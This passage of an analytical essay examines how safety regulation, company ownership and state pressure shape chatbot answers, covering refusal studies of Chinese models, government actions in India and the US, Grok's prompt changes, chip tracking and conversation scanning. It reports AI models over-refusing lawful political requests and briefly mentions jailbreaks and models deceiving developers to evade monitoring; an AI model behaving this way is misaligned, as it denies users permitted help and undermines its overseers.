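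Companies also make chatbots cautious for commercial reasons. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech tested chatbots with 268 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sport, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of them. When the group repeated the tests in 2025, the chatbots refused about 25%. Fear of regulators may explain some of these refusals, but so may fear of bad publicity. The drop suggests that companies will loosen their rules when they see an advantage in doing so.

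Inserra expects competition to help because people can switch chatbots easily. Someone who leaves a social network loses contact with friends there, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's refusals can open an account elsewhere. Switching protects users when one company is timid, but not when every leading company needs something from the same officials.

Howard's concern about licensing was therefore reasonable, because licensing could leave users with fewer companies to switch to. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, arguing that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument because it happened during a test, which rules for finished products would not have covered.

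Companies that depend on officials have a strong reason to comply early, but they sometimes refuse. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand that it drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on decisions to kill made by AI alone. Wiblin points out that even its competitors OpenAI and Microsoft supported its challenge to the government's response.

### One toolkit for weapons and politics

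The claim that refusal techniques work on any subject has the strongest technical support. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. (This is Sarah Ball, not Dean Ball.) They examine the three stages at which a developer controls what a model says.

The developer first filters the training data. A simple filter removes documents that contain listed words or come from listed websites, while a more advanced one uses a trained model to recognise unwanted material. Developers use such filters to remove pornography, personal details and junk. A censor could use a word list to remove documents that name a massacre, and a trained filter to remove those that express a political viewpoint. The resulting model cannot describe an event that was missing from its data, unless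 later training or the user supplies the information. But to filter an existing model's data, a government would have to get the developer to retrain the model from scratch.

Filtering can also affect models that the censor does not control. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because government-influenced text makes up so much of the available training data in that language.

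During post-training, developers often ask people to compare the model's answers. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the main model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. A censor could choose raters who share the government's opinions, or tell raters to mark down criticism of the government.

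Some developers rely on written principles instead, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI and OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. A censor could change these more easily, because a new principle does not require a new set of human judgements. Post-training alters the model's weights, so the change lasts, but much of the underlying knowledge remains. Further training can undo the model's refusals, and users can sometimes get round them with a jailbreak.

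Run-time controls change a model's behavior without changing its weights. The operator can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation, or use a separate classifier to block questions and answers. These controls are quick to change but can have unintended effects. Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect", apparently added to its system prompt, then also led Grok to praise Hitler. The company made that decision itself, but an official could use the same tool by persuading a company to edit its system prompt.

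Ball and Hackemann rate the methods as follows.

| Method | Access needed | Computing needed | Expertise needed | Ease of change | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The pre-training process | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Run-time controls | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

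Training changes a model most deeply but is also the most expensive method, so a government in a hurry would probably ask for a run-time control instead. To influence an open-weight model, it would have to get the developer to change the training before publishing the weights. A company that sells one model worldwide may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules to everyone than to train a separate version for each market.

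Ball and Hackemann count a control as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends, and they do not treat every refusal as misuse.

Ball and Hackemann also consider whether researchers should stop working on alignment. A libertarian might say that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous instructions, and that jailbreaks are useful "freedom insurance" against controlled models. They reply that poorly aligned models have already been linked to suicides, that criminals would exploit models without safeguards, and that alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

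Another objection is that the danger is exaggerated, because a government could just ban the models it dislikes. Ball and Hackemann accept that some governments have done so. But users would notice a ban, as they would a recall, and they may not notice a changed answer. A further objection is that democratic laws already prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that those laws work only where the rule of law is strong and governments can check what models do, including foreign ones. They add that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but might protect a company that slants its own model.

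This is not an argument against SB 53 in particular. Companies would train models to refuse some requests even without safety laws, so repealing those laws would leave refusal techniques in place. A demanding safety rule could still improve these techniques, because a company that must stop every determined terrorist from getting around refusals will also learn how to stop determined dissidents. Ball and Hackemann themselves want more public oversight, including disclosure of alignment methods to independent auditors.

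### Tests that depend on opinion

A test for a dangerous capability doesn't have to depend on the opinions a model expresses. It can measure whether the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent or breaks into a test server. A model that praises the president can get the same score as one that mocks him. Even Inserra, who considers regulation the greatest threat to expression through AI, thinks companies should prevent their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons.

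Tests for loss of control can work the same way if their terms stay technical. Engineers can test for deception by comparing what a model reports about its actions with a log of what it did. But an official could apply the word "deceptive" to a political opinion, such as criticism of tariffs. SB 53 leaves little room for that, because its reporting duty covers deception only when a model uses it against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

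Persuasion is harder to separate from opinion. To measure it, an examiner has to choose a subject and count how many people change their minds. An honest examiner can have the model argue both sides, so the score reflects its skill rather than its politics. But if the company then has to make the model less persuasive, it must decide which arguments to weaken, and officials will care most about the arguments made against them.

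The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Only the last requires an examiner to judge how a model influences people's beliefs and which ways of changing someone's mind are unfair.

A test for misinformation requires someone to decide what is true. The Senate Commerce Committee's example is the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which many people dismissed as false news. The FBI and the CIA later judged it the more likely explanation, though neither claimed certainty. A model trained on the earlier official view would have refused to discuss the theory.

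In 2024, under President Biden, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a catalogue of risks from generative AI that listed hateful content, harmful bias and "information integrity" alongside chemical and biological weapons. Biden's executive order on AI defined red-teaming to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The Senate Commerce Committee argues that this guidance, together with a testing programme for companies that had made voluntary safety pledges, was the beginning of a censorship apparatus for AI. A House Judiciary Committee report of December 2024 also accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech.

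The breadth of NIST's list justifies some of this concern, but the Senate committee offers little evidence of actual censorship. It identifies no AI answer that the programme suppressed, and concludes only that a censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time". One warning sign it cites is a Berkeley research project that tested how well language models could measure things such as the representation of race in stories.

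There is better evidence that a change of government can change what a word like "bias" means. Biden's officials wanted companies to look for bias, meaning discriminatory answers. The Trump administration sees instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias and, as Ball and Hackemann note, has pressed companies to remove them from their models. Neither administration needed Congress to pass a law.

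## Where have governments already shaped what AI systems say?

China has the most developed system for controlling what AI models say, which it runs through published rules. Governments in India and the United States have used less direct methods, including an advisory to technology companies, conditions on federal contracts and letters from a state attorney general. None of these governments relied on a law against catastrophic harm. But China and, for two weeks, India demanded official permission before release, which some AI safety advocates also want.

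### Registration and test questions in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) says the measures share some aims with AI rules elsewhere, such as encouraging innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. But Article 4 also requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

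Article 17 lets the government enforce this before the public can use a model. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed the process. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

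A company can't test a model against a phrase as broad as "core socialist values", so TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, wrote more detailed requirements. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* took 11 types of illegal information and 9 types of "unhealthy" information from China's existing rules for online content. It listed 31 risks and scored a model by the percentage of sampled answers that contained none of them. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, notes that other countries also recognise some of these risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information. The guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

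The committee issued a final version in February 2024. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. SESEC translates the title as "Basic Security Requirements", while CSET uses "Safety" instead of "Security", because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. Officials can therefore use the same word for protecting users from harm and protecting the government from criticism. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute conclude in Open Forum that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing.

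A national standard has applied since November 2025. According to a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, it calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that must pass a security assessment has little reason to ignore it.

The regulator may expect much more than these minimums. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 news report that the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer. About half of these prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The figures are second-hand and older than the national standard, so they may not describe current practice.

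The CAC also checks models after their release. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". In its public account of the results in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote, the CAC reported that one company had dropped questionable sources of training data. Others had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content", an improvement that included both filtering most parents would welcome and filtering that hides dissent.

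### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer at different rates: BaiChuan 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, all versions of Llama and GPT, refused no more than 2.8% of the time.

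Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. However, the rate was about 8% for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, so the evidence that Chinese models distort answers is less consistent than the evidence that they refuse to answer. A model can also produce a false biography because it has little information about the person.

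Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions that a user would not notice. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. It returned an error or a blank for only 12 (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning contained key terms from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 uncontroversial topics. The study had no comparison model, and word matching can count a paraphrase as an omission, so the 11% is a rough measure.

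DeepSeek's refusal rate was about 36% in Pan and Xu's study and 1.9% in the study by Qiu and colleagues. Pan and Xu counted apologies and other statements that the model could not answer, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks. Qiu and colleagues also included topics such as technology and the environment, where they found no censorship. A single censorship percentage therefore means little without the list of questions.

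Another difficulty is that a model may refuse a question about China for ordinary safety reasons. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and found that an OpenAI model also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful. The researchers then built a new set, keeping only prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and that none of three American models flagged as unsafe. About 10,030 English prompts remained.

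R1 refused outright in fewer than 3% of these cases. In the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. Naseh and colleagues selected the prompts for that behaviour, so the results don't measure how often R1 censors. They do show that R1 has political limits separate from the refusals that American developers also train into their models. The limits remained even when people ran R1 on their own computers, beyond any filter on the company's servers.

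An experiment with place names gives the clearest evidence that the political setting affects how models respond. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, four leading Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

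The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people. Refusals rose from 32.6% for requests that only expressed an opinion to 59.7% for those that would mobilise others, and they rose even when the cause supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that officials tolerated a lot of criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

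However, the models also refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, so their developers had gone further than that research would predict. Three of the models could recognise about 95% of the time that such criticism did not try to organise anyone, so they were not simply confusing complaints with protests. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because regulators punish them for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal. A safety law in a democracy could create the same incentive if it fined companies for dangerous answers but did not penalise them for refusing harmless questions.

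The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between Chinese and foreign settings was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals would greatly overestimate how freely the models answered in Chinese.

### Law, company caution or training data

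A Chinese model might avoid a subject because the law requires it, because the company is more cautious than the law requires, or because censors had already removed the subject from the model's training data. None of these studies can fully separate these three causes.

Pan and Xu tested whether training data from the censored Chinese internet explains the refusals by asking the same questions in English and Chinese. If it were the whole cause, language should make a large difference. All the models refused more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups differed much less, so it is unlikely that Chinese models refuse mainly because of weaker technology or different customers.

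The timing also suggests that the 2023 measures had an effect. The tested version of ChatGLM came out before them and refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may explain its openness.

Training data clearly matters to some extent, because models not subject to Chinese law show traces of the same pattern. Western models, for example, give censored answers in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found no such effect in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan. In the place-name experiment, American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also lists Chinese topics among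 those that OpenAI's systems flagged, although GPT-5 refused only 1.2% of all prompts in the study.

Comparisons between countries can also depend on which models researchers choose. Liu and colleagues first tried to show that Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, rather than harmful requests in general. They found a difference of 18.4 percentage points, but it could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Their place-name experiment is stronger because it compares each model with itself.

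Law is still the best explanation for much of the pattern. The measures explicitly require political restrictions, the regulator has described companies complying, and the models are most restrictive about the subjects the government cares about most. Company caution is not really a rival explanation, because a company has more reason to be cautious when a regulator can keep its product off the market.

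Models from other countries can also be selective about their own countries' politicians. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 answers were refusals, but refusals and omissions were concentrated in the models' answers to their developers' home audiences. The researchers call this censorship but do not claim it was intentional, because they could not tell why a model had left something out.

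### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking India's internet rules and criminal law.

On March 1, weeks before a general election, his ministry sent technology companies an advisory. The ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. It also told them to make sure that their AI did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry presented these requirements as part of the care that internet platforms already owed their users under rules issued in 2021.

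Start-up founders and investors objected, and Chandrasekhar replied that the permission rule applied to large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labeling rule but dropped the permission rule. By then Google had already restricted what Gemini would say about Modi.

The ministry had a respectable argument, because chatbots make things up and voters may believe them. But the advisory came so soon after an answer about the prime minister that companies could reasonably see a connection. Of the cases in democracies, this one comes closest to what critics of safety regulation fear. After a product gave a politically unwelcome answer, officials asked for a licence, saying the product was untested. Public objections quickly ended the licence requirement, but Google remained cautious.

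### Contracts and consumer law in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Its examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers in pictures.

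There is some evidence that American models differ in their politics. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Even among American models, they found significant differences related to progressive values. But an official couldn't use these differences to identify a neutral model, since a model can look progressive or conservative depending on which model it is compared with.

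In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that relies mainly on disclosure. Under the guidance, companies provide documents about a model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report bad answers, while agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights. This is much milder than a list of approved answers. Any buyer may set standards for what it buys, and a company can decline to sell to the government.

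The pressure could still reach private users if a company changed its model for everyone instead of maintaining a separate version for the federal government. The order also lets the government charge a company for the cost of removing its model if the company breaks the contract's neutrality terms, so a company could have to pay because an official considers its model's answers ideological.

Consumer protection law can apply to models that the government does not buy. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The order expressed concern that state laws, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, might force a model to give untrue answers. In 2026 the FTC took the position that ideological bias can be a form of deception.

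This theory is sound if a company advertises a neutral model while secretly instructing it to favour one party, because the customer did not get what they paid for. It is much more dangerous if the company never promised neutrality, because the FTC would then have to decide for itself what an unbiased answer looks like.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had already tried a similar argument. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a test in which several chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents for his record on antisemitism. Bailey considered the ranking factually wrong and suggested it could violate Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal records on how the companies trained their chatbots and chose what they would say.

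Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Consumer law normally deals with statements a court can check, such as the mileage of a used car, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and Bailey was objecting to its conclusion. He could influence what chatbots say without winning in court, because a company can avoid the next letter by training its chatbot to refuse such questions.

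### Grok and its owner

A company owner can change a model's politics without government help. Elon Musk promised to fix Grok's answers on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and gender, and according to Ball and Hackemann, the chatbot's tone soon changed. In May 2025 Grok also began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, sometimes in reply to unrelated questions.

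Ball and Hackemann describe this as deliberate realignment with Musk's agenda. His company, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and later published its prompts. Even by xAI's account, a single change to that prompt put a political claim in front of a great many users.

Users could see that something was wrong because Grok raised the subject so clumsily. But a rule that kept governments away from AI entirely would leave owners free to do this, probably without having to tell anyone.

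### Which powers governments used

| Case | Origin of the power | Stated justification | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 measures | General speech and media law, extended to AI | Public safety and social stability | The spread of chatbots after ChatGPT | Registration, political tests and widespread refusals |
| India, March 2024 | Internet platform rules and informal pressure | Unreliable models and fair elections | Gemini's answer about Modi | A permission rule that lasted two weeks, and a more cautious Gemini |
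| US executive order, July 2025 | Purchasing power | Accurate and neutral tools for agencies | Pictures and answers that officials considered "woke" | Contract terms and disclosure |
| FTC, 2026 | Consumer protection | Preventing deception of customers | The executive order of December 2025 | A legal theory that covers privately sold models |
| Missouri, July 2025 | Consumer protection, used as informal pressure | Factual accuracy | Rankings of presidents on antisemitism | Demands for internal records |
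| Grok, 2025 | Company ownership | Correcting answers that Musk disliked | Grok's own answers | Changed political answers |

No catastrophic-risk law appears in the table. Repealing California's SB 53 would not have prevented any of these cases, and governments evidently have other powers they can use to influence chatbots. Zou and Zhang studied China's 2023 measures and find that the measures deal particularly with the safety and security of information content. The Chinese government was extending its existing controls over websites and social media rather than stretching a law about biological weapons.

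This is evidence, though not decisive, against the claim that safety law is the most likely route to censorship. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are so new that officials have had little time to misuse them. The studies also cover only cases that became public, so they would miss an examiner who quietly asked for a different answer during a confidential review.

Comparing laws alone would miss much of the American evidence, because Bailey wrote his letters without relying on an AI law and Trump set terms for federal contracts without a new statute. The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that tested chatbots for refusals, compared AI laws in six jurisdictions in 2025 and rated the United States the most protective of expression and China the least. That ranking seems right for formal restrictions.

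OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* recommends regulating particular uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs and housing, instead of the content it produces. This approach would rule out China's Article 4 and India's demand that chatbots avoid bias. It would not deal with a model that gives a terrorist working instructions for a weapon, because the danger in that case is the content itself.

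China's approval process for AI models does justify one specific worry about safety law. Companies there register a model, test it against a bank of questions and show the regulator that it refuses what the rules require it to refuse. A licensing scheme for biological and cyber risks would need much the same process. China's standard already puts questions about privacy and discrimination in the same assessment as questions about the Communist Party, and a government that controlled the list of questions could add political ones without creating a new process.

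## How could safety oversight become surveillance of people?

A government can change what a chatbot tells people without knowing who they are, but it needs information about people to catch an attacker. How intrusive this becomes depends on what the government monitors. It could track every advanced chip and the data centres that house them without learning anything about the people who use chatbots. Cloud records identify the businesses and programmers who rent computing power, and chatbot conversations can reveal almost anything about users or other people.

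### Reports of large training runs

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to explain how they protected the model's weights and share their red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations.

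A report on a planned training run names a company and a model, so misusing it would mainly hurt companies. An official could tell a favoured developer what its rival was about to train, or open an investigation just as an expensive training run began. A training plan loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale, so a government could delete the details fairly soon with little loss.

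### Where the chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on, sometimes 10,000 at a time. In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check where their chips end up.

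One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server in a known place. The chip signs the reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could pass that test from a server in Singapore, but a reply from Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so would have to steal the key to make a distant chip appear close. According to a former engineer cited by TechSpot, the method would show which country a chip is in, but not its exact address.

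In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Trade associations also wanted someone to validate the technology globally first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. It also pointed out that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips and that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use.

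Nvidia has since weakened its own side's objection. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But shortly before a Senate hearing in December 2026, the company announced that customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

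Foreign buyers have a different objection. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access, and that Nvidia denies they do. A location check doesn't need such a backdoor, but a buyer who can't inspect the chip's software has to trust the maker that there isn't one.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, although congressional leaders had cleared it for the final version of the annual defence bill. It would let companies use on-site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip. The company that makes or operates the chips would collect the information, and the Commerce Department would receive it through reports and audits. Officials need only a chip's last confirmed country to spot a new diversion, but investigators tracing a smuggling route would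 want records going back years.

None of this shows what a chip is computing or for whom. Misuse would more likely involve favouritism. The version of the bill that a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March lets the Commerce Secretary waive some rules to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A secretary could therefore excuse a friendly exporter and enforce the rules against its rival.

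The bill would let officials locate a chip but not disable it. Foster's original plan, as Reuters reported, also included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and he intends to propose next year that advanced processors verify a licence before they connect. An official who controlled those licences could shut down a data centre remotely.

### Who rents the chips

A person who wants to train a model can rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks identify account holders. The companies would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and keep them for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. They would also report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.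 Biden's order provisionally set the compute threshold for such models at 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold applied only to the reports about training. The duty to identify customers had no such limit, so it would have covered a foreign student renting one small server for a website. It would also have affected Americans, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

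The department had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports. The identification duty rested mainly on an order from the end of Trump's first term, which he left in place. Newer rules may lead to much the same checks. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from using clusters that could train advanced models. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill cleared for the defence package, would restrict those companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. A cloud company can't obey such rules unless it knows who its large customers are and who owns them.

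A compute threshold can keep the number of those customers small. A chip like the H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The table assumes 90-day training runs and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Its last column gives the largest number of such customers a cloud with a million chips could serve at once.

| Training threshold | Chips needed | Rental cost | Most customers at once |
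|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | $140 million | 31 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | $14 million | 310 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | $1.4 million | 3,100 |
| 10²³ operations | 32 | $140,000 | 31,000 |

A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover so few customers that an official could know them all by name, and nearly all would be large companies. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ would extend the rule to university departments and small start-ups.

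Cheaper training expands the list in two ways. If chip prices fall, more customers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute, the government has to lower the threshold to keep covering it. If such methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall 81-fold over four years, and the maximum number of customers would rise from 31 to about 2,500. Even without a lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

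A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. To detect this, the companies or the government would have to combine the companies' customer records, which would create a central list of who rents computing power and how much. If the identification duty covers everyone, the list would include customers who don't train models, and an official could search it for a foreign newspaper or a human rights group.

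### What people type

AI companies already scan their users' conversations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block requests and answers resembling harmful hacking tasks. The company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It also reviews past use for signs of misuse and requires customers of its Fable model to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

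A company can't guarantee that it will delete conversations on schedule. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, was unrelated to safety, and stayed in force for several months.

American law gives companies broad freedom to monitor their own services. De Mello Barreto explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets companies examine communications with users' consent or to protect their own property. Companies may give conversations to the police in response to a valid legal demand, or voluntarily if they reasonably believe someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Traditionally, the Constitution gave Americans little protection for information they handed to a company. But the Supreme Court extended protection to phone location records in 2018,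 and de Mello Barreto thinks blanket monitoring of AI conversations could be unconstitutional for similar reasons.

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to look for it. Courts have upheld the reporting duty partly because a company that searches by its own choice is not acting for the government. If Congress copied the rule for AI, a company could avoid making reports by not looking. Congress could order companies to search, but their scanning would then look much more like a government search of everyone's conversations.

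Scanning for a rare crime produces mostly false alarms, even with a very accurate classifier. Suppose 700 of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week are planning a serious attack. If a classifier caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 693 attackers and about 700,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be planning an attack. Companies would then need either a very strict second test or thousands of staff to read users' conversations.

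A banned user can also move to another company's model, so De Mello Barreto sees a need for a central system to warn other developers. That would close the gap, but one company's mistake could then exclude an innocent person from every major AI service.

Officials might be able to misuse such monitoring just by adding a category of content to scan for. A company that scans for plans to attack a power station could also scan for protesters' plans to block the road outside it. Once the police had a copy of a protester's conversation, the company's 30-day limit on keeping conversations would not apply to that copy.

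### The flagged account in Canada

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public* reports that an automated review had flagged messages that mentioned gun violence, and that employees had discussed calling the Canadian police but decided against it.

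At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company defended its caution by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. Canadian privacy law allowed companies to disclose information about a risk of significant harm but did not require them to.

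Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened legislation if the company did not change quickly. OpenAI then told Solomon that it had already revised its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. Its reviewers are now more willing to refer users who don't mention a target, method or time, and they consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes a letter in which the company disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

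Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that mandatory reporting with a lower threshold could harm privacy. He saw little difference between asking OpenAI to report conversations and asking Google to monitor everyone's email. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expected more wrongful flags. He recalled that automated searches for child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their children in the bath. But he also supported regulation, because he didn't want companies to decide the rules alone (CityNews, *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026).

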